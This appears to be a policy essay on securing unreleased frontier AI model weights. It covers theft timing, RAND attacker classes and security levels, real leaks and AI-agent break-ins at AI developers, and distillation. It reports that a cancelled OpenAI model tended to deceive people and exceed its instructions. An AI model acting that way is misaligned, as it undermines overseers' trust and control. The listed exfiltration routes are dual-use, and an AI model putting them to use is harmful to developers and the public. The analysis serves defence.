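Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training worried the company enough that it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

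Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Staff had started using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before this release, and its weights had existed for somewhat longer than that.

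Anyone who stole the model in those weeks could have used it to find and exploit zero-days without human guidance. One flaw it found, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. When Glasswing launched, 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, though Anthropic hadn't said how many it had confirmed. A thief who ran the model on the same programs could probably have found many of these flaws again before they were fixed, even though the weights don't contain a list of them.

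Defenders used the time to reduce what a thief could do with the model. By 21 April, Mozilla had patched 271 Firefox flaws found with it, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in all. Many of those were probably still unpatched, since Anthropic said checking and patching flaws had become slower than finding them.

Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Suppose a rival would have built one at the earliest date in that range, the start of December, and needed a month to put a stolen model to use. The gain formula then gives these results:

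| Date of theft | What happened on that date | Total head start | Part of it before the public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff began using the model | 8 months | 2½ months |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Glasswing | 7 months | 1 month |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5 | 5 months | None |
| 9 August | Nothing in particular | 3 months | None |

Delaying a theft from 24 February to 7 April would have shortened the thief's total head start by less than a fifth, but the time before the public release by more than half. That early period is probably the most valuable for hacking, because few defenders outside Glasswing could use such a model to check their own software.

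The table would overstate the gain for a stronger rival. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that its model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model ten days later, so it needed roughly three months after Fable 5 to offer something comparable.

Fortune revealed Mythos Preview's existence before its launch because Anthropic had left details in a public database. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that members of a private online chat gained access to the model in April, on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about the company's habits. The group didn't take the model's weights, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users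 gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, concluded that if a random chat group could get in, China must have too. This is a guess, and it is more plausible for use of the model than for theft of its weights, because borrowing a contractor's access is far easier than copying a file of perhaps several terabytes.

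### Weaknesses in encryption

In December the concern was as much about a set of discoveries as about the models that made them. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

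Progress had been fast. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the discoveries announced in December do affect some cryptography in current use.

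The companies won't give dates, so outsiders can't tell how long this window has lasted. When it ends depends more on when everyone replaces the weak cryptography with the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, than on when the companies release the models. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, less than seven months after the announcement. Hospitals, banks and governments with older equipment will probably take longer.

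A state that stole one of these models before the warning could have looked for the same weaknesses while defenders had no reason to hurry. If the weaknesses affect message encryption, and not only digital signatures, the state could also have read traffic it had recorded earlier. Switching standards later wouldn't protect those messages.

The state might not have needed the weights, either. A mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, and a limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of a model by months wouldn't delay the theft of a few pages. Restricting who can read the findings matters more in this case, and the companies say they have done that. They have also tightened security around their most capable models.

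It is unclear how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones, and they note in their statement that there are research labs outside the United States. Preventing theft may therefore give defenders a few months before someone else makes the discovery.

The companies say they told the government promptly, so the Cipher Brief's fear that officials would learn of a new ability too late didn't come true in this case. Warning everyone else was harder. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Foreign spies also learn from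 a public warning which companies have models worth stealing.

### A model that nobody released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September because the model did badly in safety tests, tending to deceive people and exceed its instructions. Gangwar writes that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. A thief would have gained both the improvement and the dangerous tendencies.

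Weights still need protection after a release is cancelled, because they lose value mainly when a newer model appears, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in November. A thief who took GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and spent a month setting it up would have had only a few weeks before OpenAI's customers could use its successor. A rival six months behind would still have gained several months from the theft.

The stronger reason for guarding such a model is safety. If a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, a theft undoes that decision, and the thief runs the model without the developer's monitoring. The model's faults might cause the thief trouble too, but a spy agency that wanted a model to hack on its own might put up with them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches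 the public. If so, outsiders also have a reason to ask how the company stores a model it has decided not to release.

A developer could delete a cancelled model, or keep a single copy on equipment with no network connection. Neither would affect customers, but either might hinder the company's own researchers, who need the model to study why it failed.

### Measures for a short period

Before release, a developer can use protections that would be impossible for a popular product. It can keep the weights at one or two sites and wait until the last few days to send them to the data centres that serve customers. Sending two terabytes takes less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Testing the software at each data centre takes longer, but engineers could do much of it beforehand with an older model or a same-sized file of random numbers. If the weights arrived one week before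 release instead of fifteen, each of these data centres would be a pre-release target for one-fifteenth as long.

It can also let fewer people copy the weights. At the rate of spying that Dean starts from, cutting the group from 200 people to 20 lowers the chance that it includes a spy from 63% to about 10%.

Isolated storage and strict limits on outgoing data also work best at this stage, because there are no customers to serve. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 125 days to copy out a compressed two-terabyte model. Mythos Preview was first used internally 15 weeks before the public release of Fable 5, so a thief who began copying on the first day would have finished 20 days after that release.

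OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards at different stages before release, with isolated environments for models during research and close monitoring once staff begin to use them. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI introduced these measures to control what its models do, but they also leave a thief who breaks into a training system with fewer ways to send out a copy.

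### Checkpoints, testers and staff

All of these measures depend on keeping the model in a few places and away from most people, which is hard even before release. Training produces many copies, because developers save the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Anthropic's system card mentions such snapshots, and also a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards. A late snapshot may be almost as capable as the finished model, so the dangerous period begins before training ends. A thief who stole the version without safeguards wouldn't have to remove them. A developer could delete old snapshots sooner, but its researchers use them to find when a bad behaviour first appeared.

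Outside testers add to the number of people with access to a model before its release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as help with hacking and biological weapons. Testers don't need a copy of the weights to use the model, but every new connection gives an attacker something to exploit. One remedy is to have testers work on the company's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, do this in a secure environment. This arrangement works better for a few specialists than for the roughly 200 organisations that had joined Glasswing by June.

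Glasswing also shows how quickly a limited release uses up a tight limit on outgoing data. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free credits and would then charge $125 per million output tokens. If the partners had spent a quarter of the credits on output in the nine weeks before Fable 5, the model would have written 200 billion tokens, or about a terabyte of text, at 16 gigabytes a day. The compressed two-terabyte model from the earlier example could have left in eight days instead of 125 if it were hidden in that much traffic.

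Partners could also use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. This normally requires putting the weights on those companies' servers, which conflicts with distributing them late. Lindner thought thousands of people probably had access through the partners. Most could presumably use the model but not access its weights, but he still considered a leak nearly inevitable.

A developer would find heavy use by its own staff the hardest to give up, because it speeds up their work and reveals faults that tests miss. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, during monitored internal use. If Anthropic had kept the model in isolation with 20 people, it might have protected the weights better but learned about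 these faults later. Letting most staff use the model only through an interface would reduce this conflict, but some researchers would still need direct access to the weights.

### When the window never closes

A developer usually has another unreleased model by the time it releases the last one, so extra protection for unreleased models becomes permanent instead of lasting a few weeks. If it finishes a model every 53 days, OpenAI's average interval in the first half of 2026, and holds each one for 15 weeks before release, it has about two unreleased models at any moment. Permanent extra protection may still cost less than protecting every model equally, because the developer can move each model to less secure storage when it is released and keep the strictest protection for the newest one or two. A specialised research model that the company never plans to sell would have to stay under strict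 protection until something better replaced it.

A longer wait before release also gives thieves more time to steal a model while it is most valuable. AI 2027's definition of a security level allows a theft risk of about 2.6% a month, which amounts to about 3.5% over six weeks and about 8.5% over fifteen. A thief can still steal the model after release, but would then get something the public already has.

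Holding a model back also delays its benefits. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence, but Glasswing had reached about 200 of them by June. Some of those still waiting probably had software flaws that the model could have found. Anthropic was holding the model back because customers might misuse it, not because it might be stolen. On 2 June it said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 a week later.

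## Whom does partial security keep out?

Many groups besides states with rival AI programmes might want to steal a frontier model. Criminals could use it to hack and commit fraud, terrorists to develop weapons, companies to copy a competitor, and smaller governments to spy. A defence that China could eventually beat may still stop most of these groups.

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without safeguards, so the risk of misuse depends greatly on how many people or groups hold them and who they are. A government has trade, alliances and its own cities to lose, so it has some reason for restraint. A criminal gang or terrorist group has much less to lose, and a stolen model would add more to its abilities. RAND notes that Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so a model that hacks as well as an expert would make a much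 bigger difference to a gang of ten than to China.

Banerjee is not concerned about weak attackers, because states would be "worse and scarier". That is a good argument if the concern is a race between countries, since a gang that steals a model doesn't shorten any country's lead. It is less convincing if the concern is misuse, because one more reckless group can do harm even if a state already has the same model.

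### Routes that only a state can take

RAND's experts scored each class of attacker on each of the 38 routes to the weights. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80%. Counting the scores shows how the options widen as attackers get stronger:

| Attacker | Routes with at most a 20% chance | Routes with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
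| OC1 (amateurs) | 28 | 0 |
| OC2 (lone professionals) | 23 | 2 |
| OC3 (criminal syndicates, insiders) | 9 | 13 |
| OC4 (states' standard operations) | 1 | 18 |
| OC5 (top states' top priorities) | 0 | 29 |

RAND counts eight routes that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

- planting a hidden weakness in the access-control system
- reconstructing the weights from the model's answers
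- reading secrets from a machine's stray signals, such as its radio emissions
- getting past the physical access controls
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
- placing a spy in a job
- putting pressure on the company, for instance through an investor

Military takeover, a ninth route in the table, also fits the description. RAND seems not to have counted it, perhaps because even an OC5 operation scores only 2.

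If a developer closed every other route, a criminal gang would have little left to try, but a state could still use these eight. The first routes to close, though, are the 13 that give OC3 at least a 60% chance of success. They include bribery, stolen passwords and flaws in a supplier's software, and a state can use all of them too.

"Infeasible" is also too strong a word for a chance of success of up to 20%. If ten gangs each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89%. However, the scores assume a target with only basic defences, so the odds should be lower against a well-protected developer.

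### What SL3 and SL4 add

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, which does cover them, staff have to use the weights through software that makes copying hard, and several people have to approve sensitive actions. The developer also keeps the weights on dedicated machines, sweeps the building for unauthorised devices, and sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that an honest employee has no reason to touch.

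The same measures slow down an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, because the login gives the thief only the access that employee had. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, in case one fails. A developer that did all this well could probably stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled staff.

SL4 is meant to defend against intelligence agencies. The developer isolates the stored weights and, where the hardware allows, uses confidential computing to protect them while the chips are using them. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security. Some SL4 measures, such as vetting investors, testing employees' integrity, and shielding machines against eavesdropping, directly address the eight routes above.

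A developer that reached SL4 would keep out most governments. It would also keep out the strongest ones, unless they made the theft one of their few top priorities.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The claim that security can keep criminals out is therefore better supported than any estimate of how long a top-tier state would need.

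### Leaks and break-ins without a state

The two leaks that RAND mentions needed no hacking. In February 2023 Meta began giving its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Stronger security at the developers' own data centres wouldn't have helped, because other people already had the files. In each case, a single upload by one careless or rebellious person let an unlimited number of people get the model.

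The most disputed case of 2026 involved Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In October it told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. The agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

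Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customer contacts and basic account records. But it said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. They had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights.

Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward and that it cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme (which pays outsiders to find flaws), and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, as good research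 practice requires.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells security to the government, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, now security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was real and serious. He said outside software is a hard problem for every company, but Anthropic could have managed it better.

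The break-in fits RAND's table, which gives an OC3 attacker a 60–80% chance of making progress through a supplier's services or equipment. It is weaker evidence about whether such an attacker could steal the weights, because Cathedral's researchers may have been unable to get further or may have stopped because they were only running a test. Even so, salaries and private messages could help a later attacker choose which employee to bribe or deceive.

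OpenAI had a similar embarrassment a month earlier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers in India, from a small firm called Hacktron, broke into the company with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The flaws they found exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Yildirim.

These cases repeatedly involve outsiders with legitimate access, or their software. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how the private chat group that used Mythos Preview got in with help from a contractor's employee. A developer can therefore keep out many weak attackers by giving fewer outsiders copies or logins, without having to defeat a state's best hackers.

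A smaller state might prefer an insider to a hacking campaign. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. He was allegedly in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the FBI is examining whether he meant to offer information to the Saudi government. He has pleaded not guilty. If the suspicion is right, this is the kind of attack that SL3's controls on insiders and SL4's ban on devices near the weights should make harder, though a recording of a meeting is much easier to smuggle out than the weights are.

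### Ten weak attackers and one strong one

Suppose ten weaker attackers and one top-tier state all want the same model. With basic defences, each weaker attacker has a 20% chance of stealing it within a year, and the state has a 90% chance. Better defences cut the weaker attackers' chances to 1% each but make no difference to the state. The expected number of holders is the sum of the chances:

basic: 10 × 0.20 + 0.90 = 2.9

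better: 10 × 0.01 + 0.90 = 1.0

| | Basic defences | Better defences |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of thieves with the weights | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Expected number of weaker thieves with the weights | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one thief has the weights | 99% | 91% |
| Chance that at least one weaker thief has the weights | 89% | 10% |

The better defences remove nearly two-thirds of the expected holders, including nearly all of the criminals and terrorists, although they reduce the chance that the model is stolen only from 99% to 91%.

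The last two rows assume that the attackers succeed or fail independently. If all ten could use the same flaw, but each attacker's own chance of success stayed the same, the chance that at least one succeeds would be lower. The expected numbers would not change, because they depend only on the individual chances.

The benefit is larger if weaker thieves are likely to publish what they steal. Banerjee gives the example of hacktivists who believe that everyone should have the best models. If each weaker thief had a one-in-four chance of publishing, the chance that at least one published would be 40% with the basic defences and 2.5% with the better ones.

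### What the state does with its copy

The example assumes that the state keeps its copy to itself, but it might fail to. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. About a month later, attackers put one they could not have built themselves into WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files for ransom and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

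A spy agency's copy of the model weights would be harder to steal than a small hacking tool, because the file is so large. But a state that wanted to use the model widely might give copies to several companies, laboratories and military units, and the least careful of them would determine how safe the weights were. A leaked model also can't be disabled by a patch, whereas a leaked hacking tool becomes less useful once people patch the flaw it exploits.

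A state could also sell the weights. Banerjee assumes that only countries in the race for advanced AI would buy them, which would limit the spread to a few more governments. But a poor state with good hackers, such as North Korea, might sell to anyone who paid. North Korea has stolen large sums through hacking, and RAND cites estimates that it invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations. The risk of resale is another reason to distinguish between states, because a developer that could never hold off China might still hold off North Korea.

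Banerjee thinks it unlikely that a state would publish stolen weights, since admitting to the theft would hurt it diplomatically. The developer could also prove where the weights came from by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on a suspected copy. That would work on a public copy, or one that anyone could query online, but not on one that a thief sold privately and the buyer kept hidden.

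The next table adds a chance that the state, if it steals the weights, lets them reach all ten weaker attackers.

| Chance that the state's copy spreads | Expected holders with basic defences | Expected holders with better defences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Defences that stop weaker attackers but not a state keep most of their value if the state is unlikely to leak the model, but achieve little if a leak is nearly certain, because the weaker attackers will get the model anyway. Nobody has good data on how likely a leak is, but the chance is probably well below 50% in the first few months, because states have strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Even if the model does leak, that takes time, so the model is older when weaker attackers get it.

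### Weak attackers with better tools

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked seven attack routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and attacks on AI software. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, though AI has since made a large difference there.

RAND estimated that a lone professional would have a 20–40% chance of using an individual zero-day to get closer to the weights, and a criminal syndicate a 60–80% chance. A model that can find and exploit flaws by itself could close much of that gap. After Anthropic described a hacking campaign that used its AI, security researchers warned that such tools could let smaller or less experienced groups attempt complex attacks, The Express Tribune reported.

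There is some evidence that AI agents now let one person do hacking that once took a team. One Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used agents built on DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack more than 1,200 business websites in several weeks, and broke into over 100 of them. Most of the attacks failed, even though the sites were far easier targets than an AI developer, and it is unclear how much data the hacker took.

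Hacktron's three researchers and Cathedral's agents are more relevant, because they got into the leading developers' own systems. The speed of the Cathedral break-in shocked an unnamed Trump administration official, who worried that foreign competitors might not be far behind a few young founders. Those founders were not amateurs, though, since they had raised $160 million.

AI helps less with several of the attack routes that RAND attributes only to states. An armed break-in needs people and weapons, and a spy still has to get hired. AI will therefore probably bring criminal gangs closer to states in hacking well before it does so in placing agents or entering buildings. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing might no longer stop a skilled criminal group in 2026. Defenders can use the same tools to find their own flaws, so a developer can maintain its security level, but it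 has to keep testing its defenses against what weak attackers can do now.

### How long the exclusion lasts

Open-weight models limit the benefit of keeping thieves out. They trail the best closed models by a few months, so a gang that fails to steal a model this winter may be able to download a similar one by the summer.

In the example above, suppose all the thefts happen at once and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later. With the basic defences, the two expected weaker thieves would have a total of 12 months' use of the stolen model before the open-weight one appeared. With the better defences, the expected total would be 0.6 months. A lag of three months would halve both figures. The better defences would still prevent 95% of the early use, but that would amount to 5.7 months instead of 11.4.

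A few months can be enough to fix many software flaws. Preparing for AI models that help people make biological weapons would take much longer than half a year, because it might require new vaccines, better screening of DNA orders, or stocks of protective equipment.

Partial security keeps criminals from getting an ability for longer if open-weight developers remove it from their models, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits. A criminal who wanted that skill might gain more from a stolen model than from a free one with similar general scores. The stolen model would lose this advantage if someone could restore the skill to the free one with a little extra training, or if another developer released a model without removing the skill.

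## Do distillation, leaked know-how and scarce chips make delay pointless?

A rival that can't steal a frontier model can still get some of its capabilities by paying for access and training its own model on the answers, or by stealing the developer's methods. If either works nearly as well as having the weights, delaying their theft achieves little. Delay might also achieve little if the thief is short of chips, since a thief who can barely run a stolen model can't do as much with it.

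### Learning from a rival's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains another model to predict the good ones token by token. The training set can be small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this case and similar ones.

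AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it to them, and their terms of use restrict it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called this the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The companies allegedly hid behind grey-market resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model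 within 24 hours of the model's release.

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, few enough to look like a busy customer's normal use.

The agencies said distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, but gave no figure for either. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Yet even at the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, 10 billion tokens of such data would cost only $1.25 million. Any large saving must therefore come from not having to repeat the research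 that went into the copied model.

The advisory appears to be wrong in listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out, though later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they inferred this without direct evidence of state direction.

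China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation "a common practice" worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries use the technique.

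The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the foreign ministry did not answer the allegations against individual companies. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment. A flat denial is hard to believe, because Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models. But the paper doesn't show that anyone used fake accounts, or that the practice reached the scale the agencies describe.

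### How much ability does it transfer?

The answer depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, either on questions with bare answers or on worked solutions from three commercial models. The experiment used GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a test of much harder competition problems.

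| What the small model learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from commercial models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The worked solutions helped enormously on the easy test, but on the hard one they raised the score by at most five points over bare answers. A model with only 3 billion weights may be too small to learn harder mathematics, so a large Chinese model would probably benefit more.

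Narrow skills transfer well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites distillation from reasoning models as one of the techniques behind DeepSeek's efficiency. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) improved a weak model without retraining it. They compared how it and a strong model approached the same tasks, wrote down the lessons in plain language, and gave them to the weak model to read. The weak model then closed 75–95% of the gap with the strong one on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles.

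The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in April 2026 that those who distill American models can't replicate their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

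Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sides with them. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that copied answers mostly help early on, when a developer wants its model to start reasoning in an unfamiliar field such as advanced physics. A long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning follows. Distillation contributes less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Copying from a smaller model also sometimes works better than copying from the strongest one.

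Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, while the agencies say Moonshot took significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3. The two models came out only five weeks apart, which supports Lambert's view. Both could still be right, since the agencies may know what data Moonshot collected without knowing how much that data improved K3.

### What only the weights give

Someone who distils a model through a company's interface sees only the text it produces, so researchers call this *black-box* distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the probability the model gave to each possible next token and the numbers inside its layers as standard training material when the weights are available. These contain much more information than the single token the model chose. Someone who steals the weights also gets the model's full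 reasoning, which developers usually hide and which Lambert considers essential for good training data.

A distiller needs the developer to keep answering its queries. The agencies recommend that companies subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, and companies can also close accounts. Neither measure works against someone who has stolen the weights. The thief can also take a model that the public can't use yet, and has a finished model on the first day, while a distiller has only the data to train one.

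Distillation still weakens the case for delay if it lets a rival catch up sooner. But the lags of roughly three to nine months measured in 2026 already include its effect, because Chinese developers were distilling American models throughout. Subtracting more for distillation from a four-month lag, for example, would count its effect twice. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lag and make delaying a theft more valuable.

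There are signs that safeguards against distillation have begun to work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder. But *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot got around part of the problem by switching to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

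This is a case of displacement, where closing one target sends the copier to another. But the person who described the switch also said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. The account is anonymous and second-hand. Google's and Meta's latest models seem to have been good substitutes, so a developer that protects only itself may delay a rival less than it hopes.

### Stealing the recipe

A spy who can't get the weights might try to steal algorithmic insights instead, meaning the methods and design know-how used to build a model. Examples include a new way of cleaning training data, a better arrangement of the model's layers, or a way to make it run faster. These are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months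 between 2012 and 2023.

With the help of 20 experts, they extended RAND's study of weights to these methods and listed 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Six were new, including looking over an employee's shoulder, drawing an employee into an indiscreet conversation, and learning secrets from former staff. The experts worried most about such human routes. They thought even amateurs could exploit several others, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

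RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each level keeps the measures of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software on important machines that watches for intruders |
| ISL2 | Lone professionals | Encrypted disks, and sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
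| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| ISL4 | States' standard operations | Soundproof rooms, limits on foreign travel, false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Top states' top priorities | No remote work on the protected methods, living quarters on site, staff confined to one top-secret area of research |

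RAND claims only that ISL5, like SL5, could plausibly succeed. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. At higher levels, some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against a state.

Limits on outgoing data would not stop the theft of know-how. Dean counts a month's secrets as stolen if a developer loses one kilobyte, perhaps 170 words, of the ten most useful kilobytes it produced that month. He estimates that this takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing the weights, though his own figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, the kilobyte would leave in less than a tenth of a second. An employee could also memorise it and walk out.

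Many employees could leak a company's methods. Dean expected about 2,000 people at a leading American company to have broad access to its methods through 2026. He assumed that 1% of staff would be compromised that year, which would mean about 20 of those people passing secrets to the other side. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important methods.

### Does guarding the weights just move the theft?

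Better protection for the weights might push spies toward stealing methods, if they have to choose between the two. An agency with ten good officers may send them after employees' knowledge once the weights become too difficult to steal. But stealing methods takes so few resources that a serious state will probably do it whether or not it can also get the weights. In that case, better protection for the weights doesn't cause any additional theft of methods, and it still prevents or delays the theft of the weights.

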